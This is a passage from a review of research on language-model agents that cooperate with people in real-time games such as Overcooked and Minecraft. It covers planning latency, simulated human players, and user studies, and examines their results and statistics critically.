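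Results from a game with a single cook support the same conclusion. The rules alone scored 65 points, more than DPT-Agent scored with any of 15 models, playing without the partner description because there was no partner. DPT-Agent's best score was 60, with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a slow model that scored −43 when it chose each skill directly. GPT-4o scored 46 when it chose skills directly, with a delay of 0.9 seconds, but only 21 inside DPT-Agent. The design helped slow models, but its extra layers seem to have hurt a model that was already quick.

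The language model should contribute more when there is a partner, because fixed rules can't adjust when someone else is handling the beef. But Zhang and colleagues give no score for the rules alone with a partner, so their results don't show whether the model improved on the rules. The description of the partner by itself raised the average score only slightly, from 44 to 47. Excluding QwQ-32B, ten models did better with the description and six did worse.

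### Planning during the action in Minecraft

Skills in Minecraft can take minutes, so the agent usually has something to do while the model generates the next action. In the system Li and colleagues built in 2025, every agent runs two processes at once. One carries out the current skill, while the other repeatedly prompts the model for the next action, giving it the latest observations, team chat and current action.

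The model's answer goes into a buffer with room for one action, where it replaces any earlier answer. When the agent finishes its current skill, it takes whatever action is in the buffer. If the model has chosen three actions during a long walk, the agent carries out only the third. The model also marks each new action as urgent or not. If the action is urgent, the program stops the current skill and starts the new one immediately.

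Li and colleagues calculate the time this saves. If the agent plans and acts in turn, n actions take

T_serial = Σ (plan_k + act_k)

where plan_k is the time the model needs to plan action k and act_k is the time the agent needs to carry it out. If the agent plans each action during the one before, and nothing interrupts it, the total is

T_parallel = plan_1 + Σ max(plan_k, act_(k−1)) + act_n

with the sum running from the second action to the last. Suppose each plan takes 4 seconds and three actions take 10, 20 and 6 seconds. In turn, they take 12 + 36 = 48 seconds. In parallel, they take 4 + 10 + 20 + 6 = 40. The agent saves the planning time for every action except the first, for which it has to wait. (Li and colleagues' approximate formula for the saving counts the first plan as well, which would give 12 seconds instead of 8.)

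Planning while the agent acts saves a large share of the time on short actions but very little on long ones. If a skill takes three minutes, overlapping it with 4 seconds of planning saves about 2%. The model also makes about 45 plans in those three minutes, and the agent discards nearly all of them, so the extra responsiveness requires many model calls.

Li and colleagues consider the time saved less important than the ability to react. They had teams with parallel planning fight teams that alternated between planning and acting, with identical equipment and ten fights for each team size. The teams with parallel planning had a clear advantage, which the researchers attribute mainly to agents being able to interrupt an attack to switch targets or restore their health.

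Teams with parallel planning also fought Minecraft's strongest monsters without pausing the game. Against the Ender Dragon, teams of three agents lost all 12 fights, teams of five won 5 of 12, teams of ten won 11 and teams of twenty won all 12. When teams of ten received images instead of text descriptions, they won only 6. Processing images took longer and gave less accurate information, so slower replies only partly explain the drop.

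Two published examples show how the system handles a player's messages. In one, the player mentions having some beef and asks Steve to hunt a pig. Steve isn't doing anything that needs interrupting, and the model chooses a skill to obtain pork chops, though it sets the quantity at ten. In the other, Steve is fighting the dragon with 1.2 of his 20 health points left, and the player tells him to stop attacking and recover. The model marks its new action as urgent, and Steve eats a golden apple. These examples are only illustrations, so they don't show how often the model judges urgency correctly.

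### Trained controllers under a language model

The 2026 shooting-game system by Hösch and colleagues at Electronic Arts is fast because its language model, Gemma 3 27B, only assigns skills to two agents. The prompt limits its answer to two numbers, one skill for each agent, with no explanation. Each skill has its own controller, trained by reinforcement learning, so an agent keeps dodging and shooting between the model's decisions. A hand-written script like the one in the Hierarchical Language Agent works well for walking to a chopping board, but writing one for aiming at a moving enemy would be much harder.

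Hösch and colleagues also had 15 people play against agents directed by the language model, agents that followed hand-written rules, and agents that had learned the whole game by reinforcement learning. Nine participants chose the language model's agents as the most human-like, five chose those that had learned the whole game, and one chose the rule-based ones. Some said the agents adapted to how they played, while others found the constant jumping artificial. The average rating for human-likeness was 2.8 out of 5, just below neutral.

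The language model's team beat human teams in 26% of games, compared with 13% for the rule-based team and 1% for the fully trained one. It had done slightly worse than the rule-based team when the two played each other, so results against programs were a poor guide to results against people.

None of the participants had these agents as teammates, so the ratings are weak evidence of what joining them would be like. Unpredictable movement that makes an opponent interesting could be infuriating in a teammate who is supposed to be covering the door. The agents also couldn't take requests, because the prompt contains only the rules and the state of the game.

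### Reasoning that keeps up with the game

All of these designs give the model a snapshot of the game and wait for a finished answer. AgileThinker, presented in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), instead uses two models so that it can act before the reasoning is finished. One model reasons at length about a longer plan. Towards the end of each game step, a faster model receives the latest state and the reasoning so far, and chooses an action.

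Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker in three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and Overcooked with a scripted partner. As time pressure increased, the average score of an agent that finished its reasoning before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. But they measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, and even their fastest game allowed 4,000 tokens per step. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need 40 seconds to produce that many. The results support the idea of sharing unfinished reasoning, but they don't show that it works at the speed of a live game with a person.

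Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, came much closer to that speed, with as few as 50 tokens per step. They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose how long to reason, instead of adding a second model. A model trained in paused games scored 0.02 in Snake at the fastest speed. Training in live games raised this to 0.55, inserting each new game state into the model's reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure during training raised it to 0.85. The inserted states let the model revise an outdated decision while it is still reasoning. Both games tested, Snake and Frogger, are single-player, so nobody knows yet whether the method would help an agent keep up with a teammate.

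### How soon a request takes effect

The four designs that control teams or teammates differ most in how they would treat a player who suddenly shouts an order.

| Design | What runs while the model thinks | What can change the current action | How soon a spoken request takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Language Agent | The small model and the script | The small model's next choice of skill | About 1 second for a first response; longer if the request needs interpreting |
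| DPT-Agent | The rules | A new list of urgent tasks | Not tested; new lists took 2 to 36 seconds on average, depending on the model |
| Parallel planning and acting | The current skill | An action that the model marks as urgent | One to two planning calls, usually several seconds |
| Planner with trained controllers | The controllers | The model's next choice, about twice a second | The agents take no requests; a similar system might need up to a second |

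These times leave out speech recognition, which has to finish before any of the models receives the request.

In the Minecraft system, the player waits one to two planning calls for a response, depending on when the message arrives. If it arrives just before the program sends the next prompt, the model can respond to it in that call. If it arrives just after, the model has to finish a plan made without it before starting one that includes it. With 4-second calls, the wait is between 4 and 8 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a request to fetch pork chops, but Steve, with 1.2 health points left, could easily die before the model responds. The Hierarchical Language Agent avoids this wait by starting to interpret a request as soon as it arrives.

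The systems that respond quickly also limit what a player can ask for. The small model's 21 skills cover most of what a cook does in that kitchen, but the shooting game has only four. Gemma could turn "fall back" into a retreat within a second, but it has no skill for "watch the left side until I've reloaded". The Minecraft system is slower but can choose from a large library of skills and specify details such as the item, quantity and weapon.

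Some interruptions don't need a language model. BayesBeliefAgent's contradiction test is ordinary code, so it can detect that a partner has changed jobs without waiting for the model to reply, although choosing a new job still takes a model call. Code could also handle a few urgent words. If a player shouts "stop", the program could halt the character at once and then use the model to interpret what the player wanted.

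## Tests with simulated human players

Measuring how well an agent works with people takes many games. *CollabBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cooperate with different kinds of players, tests every model in 225 games in each of two player positions, and each round of training takes another 32 games. Real players are expensive, they improve with practice, and volunteers are often alike. For example, the 15 people who tried the agent trained on CollabBench had an average age of 22.

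Many researchers therefore use a simulated player, a program that takes the person's place. It can play with every version of an agent under the same conditions, and researchers can create hundreds of different ones. Some simulated players imitate recordings of human play. Others are language models with a prompt to act like a particular type of person. (Partners trained to prefer certain jobs, like those in the tests of BayesBeliefAgent, are another option.)

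### Partners that imitate recorded play

To build an imitation model, researchers record people playing and train a small network to predict each player's next move from the state of the game. The network then plays the game by making the moves it predicts. But the recordings show how people behaved with the partners they had, so the network may react unrealistically to a new kind of agent.

In *CausalPlan*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) used five imitation models as partners for a Llama 70B agent in Overcooked-AI. Many smaller language models sometimes choose actions that make no sense at that moment, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up. To address this, CausalPlan gives each action a second score that doesn't come from the language model.

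To produce these scores, a reinforcement-learning agent first plays 200,000 steps. A network then learns to predict that agent's next action from its previous action and the state of the kitchen. In the process, it learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each link, for example from "the pot holds two onions" to "put an onion in the pot". An action's causal score is the sum of the weights of all the links that currently apply. The program combines it with the language model's probability for that action:

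combined score = γ · (model's probability) + (1 − γ) · (causal score)

The setting γ was 0.5 in most tests. The program turns the combined scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. It then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. If the model proposes no valid action, the agent takes the action with the highest causal score.

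In this example, an agent has just picked up an onion and the pot already holds two. The network learned the weights below for Cramped Room, but the model's probabilities are invented. The example ignores any other links.

| | Put the onion in the pot | Put it on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Causal score | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.55 |
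| Final probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The causal score makes the pot the more likely choice, but the agent still puts the onion on the counter 40% of the time. The softmax step makes any agent less decisive. When γ is 1, the causal score has no influence, and if the model gives one of two actions a 90% probability, the printed formula reduces it to 69%. This may partly explain why agents did worse in tests with γ set to 1.

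"Causal" is also a strong word for a network that learns what one particular agent tended to do. In Cramped Room, a Llama 8B agent scored 121 points without causal scores, 125 with scores learned from Llama's own play, and 151 with scores learned from the reinforcement-learning agent. Most of the gain seems to come from the habits of the reinforcement-learning agent, which is the better player.

CausalPlan scored highest in eight of ten combinations of layout and player position when paired with the imitation models. On average, it scored about 30% more than the same language model without the causal scores and about 32% more than the best reinforcement-learning agent. No person took part in these tests, although Nguyen and colleagues call them a human player evaluation.

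CausalPlan ran too slowly for a person to have realistically taken part. With Llama 70B, a 400-step game took about 68 minutes, or ten seconds a step, compared with 40 minutes without CausalPlan. At a quarter of a second per step, the same game would last 100 seconds. The imitation model waits however long each step takes, so its scores don't measure how the delay would affect a human partner.

### From personality traits to ways of playing

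Imitation models need recordings of human players, and few exist of, say, anxious people playing cooperative games. *CollabBench* instead uses language models to simulate such players in two games. In the household game, two players search a home for objects and bring them to the right place. The cooking game is Overcooked-AI with an added action for sending messages.

A prompt that only describes someone as "highly conscientious" gives a model little idea of what that person would do with an onion. The researchers therefore built their player profiles in several steps:

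1. They wrote prompts with a low, medium or high level of each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Three language models played the games with these prompts, and a program recorded their reasoning and actions.
2. The program cut the records into short segments and grouped similar ones. A language model then summed up each group in a profile that links a way of playing to a personality.
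3. Each profile went into the prompt of a new simulated player, which played three games. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the player's reasoning fitted the personality and whether its actions fitted the reasoning.
4. The researchers kept up to 30 of the best-rated profiles for each task, and experts checked them.

The resulting types include the Proactive Leader, who hands out jobs; the Independent Loner, who avoids talking; and the Anxious Doubter, who keeps asking for confirmation, rechecks items, and picks things up only to drop them again.

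In the household game, the judge's rating for each kind of consistency is the average over the three games of

5 − 0.5 D − 0.1 M + 0.1 L

D is the total of the penalties for out-of-character moments, each between 1 and 5. M is the largest single penalty, and L is the number of decisions. Including L keeps long games from scoring badly just because they offer more chances to break character. A game with ten decisions and penalties of 3, 2 and 1 has D = 6 and M = 3, so it scores 5 − 3 − 0.3 + 1 = 2.7.

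The evidence that this filter improved the profiles is mixed. Before filtering, 45% of the segments most similar to a given household segment came from the same profile, compared with 55% afterwards. But with fewer profiles left, more matches would occur by chance. The average difference between segments from the same profile hardly changed, so the players don't seem to have become more consistent.

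### Harder partners, or just slower ones

When DeepSeek-V3.1 controlled both characters, partners with varied personalities raised the number of steps in the household game by 9.3% and lowered cooking scores by 23.1%, compared with partners that simply worked efficiently. *CollabBench* presents this as a sign that diverse players are harder to work with.

Some of the loss came from the design of the test, however. The simulated player has instructions to follow its personality even when that isn't the best choice for the team, and a partner who hesitates will lower the score however well the agent adapts. The player is also encouraged to send messages, each of which takes up a turn, whereas the standard cooking games used ProAgent, which sends no messages.

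One test with GPT-5.2 estimated how much an agent could gain by understanding its partner better. In one version, GPT-5.2 received the partner's profile, the partner's latest reasoning and action, and advice on how to treat people. It finished the household tasks in about 61 steps as the first player and 60 as the second, compared with 67 and 63 without this help. Its cooking score rose from 135 to 143 as the first player and fell from 137 to 135 as the second. Because the help made little difference in cooking, most of the loss in cooking performance probably came from the partners' own play or from GPT-5.2's inability to use the information.

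### Training for speed and for kindness

The researchers also used the simulated players to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a combination of two kinds of reward. Each turn, the model writes its reasoning, a message and an action, but its partner receives the message only if the action is to send it.

The efficiency reward comes at the end of the game. In the cooking game, it is the score divided by 100. In the household game, it is 1 for finishing within 40 steps and e^(−0.025 · (steps − 40)) after that, so finishing in 60 steps earns 0.61 and in 80 steps earns 0.37.

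The affective reward, which scores how the agent treats its partner, comes at every turn. The agent gets 0.01 for sending a message, loses 0.1 for an invalid action, and gets up to 0.25 from a judge model that rates its helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. The judge receives the partner's profile, while the agent has to infer the partner's personality from the game. The model plays each task eight times, and the training program reinforces the choices that earned more than the average for those eight attempts.

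The table shows the main results. Each pair of figures gives the agent's results as first player and then as second player. Affective scores run from 0 to 5.

| | Qwen 7B before training | Qwen 7B after training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, steps needed | 84.5 / 90.0 | 71.6 / 63.7 | 67.5 / 63.0 |
| Household, helpfulness | 1.22 / 1.04 | 1.43 / 1.45 | 2.66 / 2.72 |
| Household, empathy | 2.50 / 2.30 | 3.33 / 3.02 | 3.07 / 3.32 |
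| Cooking, score | 86.9 / 85.9 | 99.2 / 102.4 | 135.2 / 137.1 |
| Cooking, helpfulness | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 1.63 / 1.88 |
| Cooking, empathy | 1.86 / 1.88 | 2.12 / 2.08 | 2.27 / 2.52 |

*CollabBench* reports average gains of 19.5% in efficiency and 24.4% in affective scores. The affective figure is the average of 12 percentage changes. The largest, 63%, is a rise in helpfulness from 0.45 to 0.74, which is still very low. In the household game, though, the small model nearly caught up with GPT-5.2 in speed and empathy.

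The trained agent also had an advantage it wouldn't have with a stranger, so the results provide little evidence about ad hoc teamwork. In the cooking game, the researchers trained and tested it on the same five layouts with the same 75 profiles. In the household game, the ten test tasks were new, but the training partners were slightly altered versions of the test partners.

The affective reward also slowed the agent down. An agent trained without it needed only 58 steps as the first player and 55 as the second, but it gradually stopped talking to its partner. An agent trained with a partner that had no personality needed 56 steps in either position, so practice with varied personalities evidently wasn't necessary for speed, even though the test partners had them.

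Both of these faster agents received much lower affective scores, but the scoring formula explains some of the gap. For each of the three qualities, DeepSeek-V3.1 looks for faults in segments of three decisions, and the score for the game is

5 − 0.8 · (faults per segment) − 0.8 · (points lost in the worst segment) − (penalty for silence)

The penalty of up to 2 points applies when messages make up less than 15% of the agent's decisions. An agent that made one fault per segment and lost 3 points in its worst segment would score 5 − 0.8 − 2.4 = 1.8. If it never sent a message, its score would drop to 0. An agent that does exactly what its partner needs without sending messages can't score well, although some players might like it best.

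### Varying how much the person does

Simulated players can also differ in how much they take part. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale, from an agent that works alone to a person who does the work with an agent on call. It tests three of these levels: the agent alone, an equal partnership, and a person who takes the lead. The six test areas are customer service in retail, telecoms and airlines, along with coding, research and bargaining, and none of them is a game.

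GPT-4.1 completed 13% of the research tasks alone, 67% in an equal partnership and 70% with the simulated person in the lead. In the last setting, the person led only by volunteering predetermined information at a fixed point. Across coding and research, this input led to success on 27 tasks that had failed in the equal partnership, but to failure on 13 that had succeeded. Wu and colleagues attribute those 13 failures to input that came too early or distracted the agent.

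The same comparison would suit a cooking game, where a person can work alongside the agents or direct them as head chef. It would need a more independent simulated player, because GPT-4.1 served as the agent, the person and the judge in these tests. Wu and colleagues tried other models as the person on some of the tasks, and human reviewers checked a sample of the scenarios, but a realistic scenario doesn't guarantee that the simulated person behaves realistically.

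### Do the simulated players behave like people?

*CollabBench* doesn't compare its simulated players with real ones. Its main argument for their realism is that the results fit intuition: teams did well with players who communicate and plan, and badly with players who hesitate or avoid talking. But a model prompted to hesitate will waste time whether or not it hesitates the way a person does.

Two other checks also give only limited evidence that the simulated players act like real people. When Qwen2.5-72B played the profiles, its game scores correlated with those from DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.82 in the household game and 0.75 in cooking. This is evidence that the profiles have a stable effect, but both models may misrepresent people in the same ways. Human raters who reviewed the games also largely agreed with DeepSeek's affective scores, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. They saw similar faults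 in the agent, which supports using DeepSeek as a judge but doesn't show that a real teammate would have acted as the simulated one did.

DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner, filters the profiles and gives the affective scores. If its picture of anxious players is wrong, and they don't actually announce their worries and calm down when reassured, it would still play them that way, rate the performance as in character, and give agents higher scores for reassuring messages. There is no clear sign that its scoring favours DeepSeek as an agent. It gave GPT-5.2 higher affective scores than itself in the household game and mostly lower ones in the cooking game.

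The prompt makes the simulated players unusually easy to work with in some ways. A player without a clear plan must follow the agent's instructions. In the household game, every player must send a message after finding an object or finishing part of the task, even the Independent Loner, a character defined by avoiding such messages. The players also choose from a list of legal actions, so they can't press the wrong button or overlook a pot at the edge of the screen.

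Comparisons in simpler games give more reason for caution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. Most of the open models tested either cooperated a lot in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, in which models were generally fairer and more cooperative than people. In one from 2023, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

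Simulated players can also vary less than real people, although variety is a main reason for using them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open models with people in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. The groups of models matched the overall level of human cooperation, but their members differed less from one another than people did. CollabBench's personality prompts may counteract this, since they roughly doubled the spread of results in the household game. It is unknown whether real players differ by that much or in those ways.

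Researchers could compare simulated players with real ones by recording a few dozen people in the same kitchens and measuring how often each group stands idle, sends messages, changes jobs or ignores a request. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly studied the effects of personality both in simulations and with real users, though not in cooperative games.

Simulated players can still expose faults that don't depend on a realistic personality. In one of CollabBench's worst games, played on the Forced Coordination layout, the agent had to pass onions and plates across a shared counter to an anxious partner. The agent covered the counter with onions and left no room for a plate, so the partner couldn't serve the soup, and a calm human couldn't have either.

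## Tests with real people on the team

Researchers need to test with real people because simulated players don't get bored and can't report whether the agent kept getting in their way.

Tests with human players can address three separate questions: whether the team scores more than the person would alone, whether it scores more than the agents would without the person, and whether the person enjoys the game and stays involved. The answers can differ. For example, three capable agents might triple a beginner's score but leave the beginner with nothing to do, so the team would do just as well without the beginner.

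### Twelve people in MindAgent's kitchen

In 2023, Gong and colleagues tested their central planner with 12 people, one person at a time. Each person played level 3 under five conditions, in random order: alone; with one, two or three agents directed by GPT-4; and with agents that chose valid actions at random. The game advanced one step per click, so neither GPT-4's delay nor the players' keyboard skills affected the results. After each game, the player rated the experience on a five-point scale.

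People completed a larger share of the orders with GPT-4's agents than alone, whether they had one, two or three agents (p < 0.001). If the agents made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be less than one in 1,000.

A team can easily beat a person cooking alone, though, because it can take more actions. In a game of 60 steps, one person can take 60 actions, while a person and three agents can take 240 between them. The random agents could have served as a check, because they add actions without choosing them sensibly. But Gong and colleagues report tests of success only against playing alone and between team sizes.

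Adding a second or third agent helped much less than adding the first. Success was generally higher in larger teams, but neither two agents (p = 0.774) nor three (p = 0.231) did significantly better than one. The study therefore supports the hypothesis that people get more done with agents, but not that they get more done with more agents. A modest gain is hard to detect with 12 people, so the extra agents may still have helped. In tests without people, level 3 had been unusually favourable to larger teams, so the benefit might be even smaller on other levels.

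The players had more fun (p = 0.0126) and felt more productive (p = 0.0104) with GPT-4's agents than alone. With more agents on the team, players depended on the agents more but didn't find them more helpful, predictable or trustworthy. Players often commented that they felt sidelined and less involved in the larger teams.

### Sixty games from twelve people

Gong and colleagues report the overall effect on success as F(4,55) = 28.11. F compares the differences between conditions with the variation within each condition. In this design, the first number in brackets is the number of conditions minus one (5 − 1 = 4), and the second is the number of games minus the number of conditions (60 − 5 = 55).

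That calculation is right for 60 people who play one game each. When 12 people play five games each, the standard analysis first removes the differences between players, and the second number becomes (5 − 1) × (12 − 1) = 44. The published figure therefore fits an analysis that treated the 60 games as played by 60 different people.

An invented example shows why this matters.

| Player | Orders completed with one agent | With three agents |
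|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 60% |
| Ben | 70% | 80% |
| Cara | 90% | 100% |

Each player gains ten percentage points from the extra agents. Comparing each player's results with and without those agents shows the same gain every time. If the six games are treated as unrelated, the two group averages still differ by ten points, but results within each group differ by up to 40 points, so the gain looks like noise.

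Gong and colleagues may therefore have missed a real benefit from the second or third agent. Their main finding is more reliable, because this mistake usually makes differences harder to detect, though it does the opposite if people who do well in one condition tend to do badly in another. However the analysis handles the games, five games by one person are weak evidence of how other people would play.

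### Two live kitchens

Liu and colleagues tested how people react to an agent that keeps them waiting, which the clickable kitchen couldn't show. They used the Hierarchical Language Agent, which combines a large model, a small one and a script. They invited 60 volunteers, 15 for each of four maps, and compared the full agent with two versions, each without one of the models. Each volunteer practised with all three agents, then played one game with each, aiming for the highest score.

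| Agent | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model and script | 81 | 33 | 102 | 61 |
| Small model and script | 93 | 58 | 104 | 71 |
| All three layers | 114 | 100 | 130 | 117 |

Each order was worth 15 to 20 points. On average, the full agent scored 42% more than the version with only the small model. The lead was widest on Partition, where the players are completely separated and need each other for every order, and on Quick, which has more orders at once and a faster pace.

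The slowest agent, in which GPT-3.5 chose the skills itself, also wasted the most effort. Only 27% of its serving actions were useful, while all of the full agent's were. Volunteers clearly preferred the full agent, which led the GPT-3.5 version by up to 50 percentage points in the final games.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of DPT-Agent with 71 students, 68 of whom provided valid data. Of these, 36 cooked in a ring-shaped kitchen (map 1) and 32 in a different layout (map 2). Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents. All four agents used GPT-4o mini and had a layer of fixed rules. One used ReAct, one used Reflexion, which adds a review of past mistakes, and the other two were DPT-Agent with and without its written description of the partner.

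Students then ranked the agents. The preference figures in the table are average points per student, on a scale from 4 for first place to 1 for last.

| Agent | Map 1, score | Map 1, preference | Map 2, score | Map 2, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99 | 2.4 | 115 | 2.0 |
| Reflexion | 98 | 2.2 | 120 | 2.3 |
| DPT-Agent, no partner description | 103 | 2.5 | 152 | 3.0 |
| DPT-Agent, complete | 112 | 2.8 | 161 | 2.8 |

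On map 2, the complete agent's lead of about 46 points over ReAct is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 13-point lead on map 1 is less certain, because the standard errors of the two averages are 5 and 10 points. The partner description added eight or nine points on each map. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the gain.

On map 2, students preferred the version of the agent without the partner description, even though it scored slightly lower. It did 62% of the work, compared with 59% for the complete version, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may prefer partners who work more. A difference of three percentage points would be hard to notice in a two-minute game, so there may be another reason.

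### A partner model that people noticed but didn't need

Many of the same researchers had studied partner descriptions more closely the year before, in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). "Theory of mind" is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. They recruited 80 people to play a real-time burger-cooking game and used the data from 68. Each person played three games with an agent that regularly wrote a description of the player's habits and plans, and three with an agent that didn't. Both agents used GPT-4o mini on top of fixed rules.

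The researchers also split the participants into four groups according to who could send messages. People clicked buttons with set phrases, mostly to say that the team needed a particular item. The agent wrote its own messages, each shorter than ten words. The table shows the average of each person's best score in three games.

| Who could send messages | People | No partner model | With partner model |
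|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 17 | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 16 | 164 | 165 |

Across all 68 people, the average score was about 171 both with and without the partner model. In the earlier test, where the teammate was a program, the same partner model had raised the average from 116 to 136. A likely explanation is that people, unlike the program, adjust to the agent, so it matters less whether the agent adjusts to them.

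People agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the agent that had a partner model. The effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation. Most people judged the agent's understanding by whether its actions complemented their own. In the two groups where people could send messages, they also found the game easier with this agent, although they didn't score higher.

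Messages seemed to make teams perform worse. Silent teams scored highest. Teams with two-way messages scored lowest, about 15 points below the silent teams, which is the value of the cheapest burger. Teams with two-way messages also had more failures, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

However, most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. The "only the person" group therefore played almost the same game as the silent group, yet scored about seven points less, which suggests roughly how much two groups can differ for reasons that have little to do with talking. A better comparison is between people who received messages from the agent, who averaged about 167 points, and people who didn't, who averaged about 176. By that comparison, the agent's messages lowered scores by around half a burger per game.

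Most participants who received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them while cooking, and watched what the agent was doing instead. Some noticed that the messages didn't match the agent's actions. But people who managed to read the messages said the messages saved them work, because they could leave a job alone once the agent had claimed it.

### When talk is worth the attention

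A kitchen where both cooks can see everything gives them little to tell each other, so talk might be worth more on a harder map. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with 16 people, who each played 12 one-minute games of Overcooked. The games covered every combination of three maps and four styles of agent, all based on language models:

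- The inactive agent never talked.
- The passive agent responded to requests.
- The active agent also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds.
- The "superactive" agent told the person what to do at every subtask.

On the easy map, frequent advice didn't help. On the medium map, the superactive agent's teams scored more than the passive agent's. On the hard map, the active agent did best, followed by the superactive agent and then the two quieter ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the superactive agent's advice wasn't good enough for the hard map, so people spent effort reading and correcting it.

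I would not rely much on the scores, for two reasons. A correct soup was worth 53 points, while the averages were 31 points on the medium map and 27 on the hard one, so a single delivery could decide a comparison. The paper also gives two conflicting averages for the passive agent on the easy map, 83.6 points and "close to 40". The average for all four agents on that map was 53.6, so the passive agent was either the best of the four or below average, depending on which figure is correct.

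The game also paused whenever the person and the agent discussed strategy. Talking therefore took attention but no playing time, which favors talkative agents.

Liu and colleagues turn their results into a rule for how much an agent should talk:

| | The model can handle the task | The model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can handle it** | Occasional suggestions | Answer requests, or make occasional suggestions |
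| **The person can't** | Constant guidance | Answer requests, or make occasional suggestions |

The right-hand column of the table is sensible, since bad advice is worse than silence. The top left cell is harder to defend, because more than half the participants on the easy map preferred the agent that never talked. Nobody has tested an agent that follows the rule. Such an agent would first have to work out how good the player is.

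Talking before the game avoids dividing the player's attention. Sweetser's review describes a 2023 system by Guan and colleagues in which a language model drew up a plan so that the person and the agent both knew their responsibilities. The system did better in Overcooked-AI than agents trained by earlier methods, both with a simulated player and with real people. However, a plan made in advance can't cover surprises.

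### Slower games, and more than one agent

Players have more time to talk in Minecraft. In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 28 experienced players complete a quest with two characters controlled by GPT-4. Elena, a village healer, asks the player to rescue Alaric, who is stuck on a floating island full of spiders. The player has to gather materials, build a path up to the island, fight the spiders and find Alaric's sword. Players could type or speak and had 30 minutes.

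All 28 players talked to Elena, 24 gathered materials, 18 built the path, and a quarter finished the quest. Building the path took even skilled players about ten minutes, and most of those who dropped out at that stage lacked the time, the skill or the enthusiasm. Nobody attempted the quest without help from Elena and Alaric, so the figures don't show whether that help made success more likely.

The conversations were useful to both sides because each could tell the other things it didn't know. Elena could explain to a beginner how to make it daytime or gather blocks. Players told the characters about things that their prompts didn't include, such as an approaching monster. When Alaric fell into a pit, he asked the player to place some blocks for him to climb on. Two cooks in a small kitchen, by contrast, already know most of what they can tell each other.

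Talk also caused some trouble. In one game, Alaric said he had handed over a sword, and the player had to point out twice that he was still holding it. The program reported failed actions to GPT-4, so the characters could often admit a mistake and try again. Players said this made the errors easier to accept.

The quest is a weak test of a team of one player and two agents, because the player mostly deals with one agent at a time. Elena is in the village, Alaric is on the island, and their prompts forbid them to talk to each other.

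Shaji, Hassan and colleagues paired each of 27 people with one agent in a two-dimensional puzzle game for their 2026 paper, *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*. The players have to colour boxes to match a pattern, and some colours require a tool such as an axe or a pickaxe. Each player starts with only one type of tool, so neither can finish alone. Participants liked that the agents stayed focused on the task, took the initiative and put their plans into words, but they wanted faster responses and more human-like interaction. Spoken plans were welcome here probably because the partners needed each other's tools and, with no burgers cooking, were under less time pressure.

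The table compares the tests in which people had language-model agents as teammates.

| Test | People | Agents per team | Pace | Talk | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAgent, 2023 | 12 | 1 to 3 | One step per click | No | More orders completed than alone; no significant gain from extra agents |
| Hierarchical Language Agent, 2024 | 60 | 1 | Live, but typing pauses the game | Both ways | 42% more points than with the small model only |
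| Minecraft quest, 2024 | 28 | 2 | Live | Both ways | 18 built the path; a quarter finished |
| Mutual Theory of Mind, 2024 | 68 | 1 | Live | Varied by group | Partner model didn't change the score; silent teams did best |
| Adaptive communication, 2024 | 16 | 1 | Pauses for strategy talk | Four levels | More talk helped on harder maps |
| DPT-Agent, 2025 | 68 | 1 | Live | No | Clear lead over ReAct on one of two maps |
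| Colour puzzle, 2026 | 27 | 1 | Players wanted faster replies | Both ways | Positive ratings |

There is little published evidence on how people play with several agents at once. Ubisoft's Teammates gives the player two squad members, but the company hasn't published results. Minecraft studies have mostly used one agent, as in *MineNPC-Task*, which had eight players. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) also pairs one person with one agent, MINDcraft's Andy, and warns that such agents can't handle a request as broad as building a house from given materials.

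Larger recent studies with people mostly use agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* had 119 participants, and its agent scored significantly higher than two other trained agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72, a far wider age range than the student samples above.

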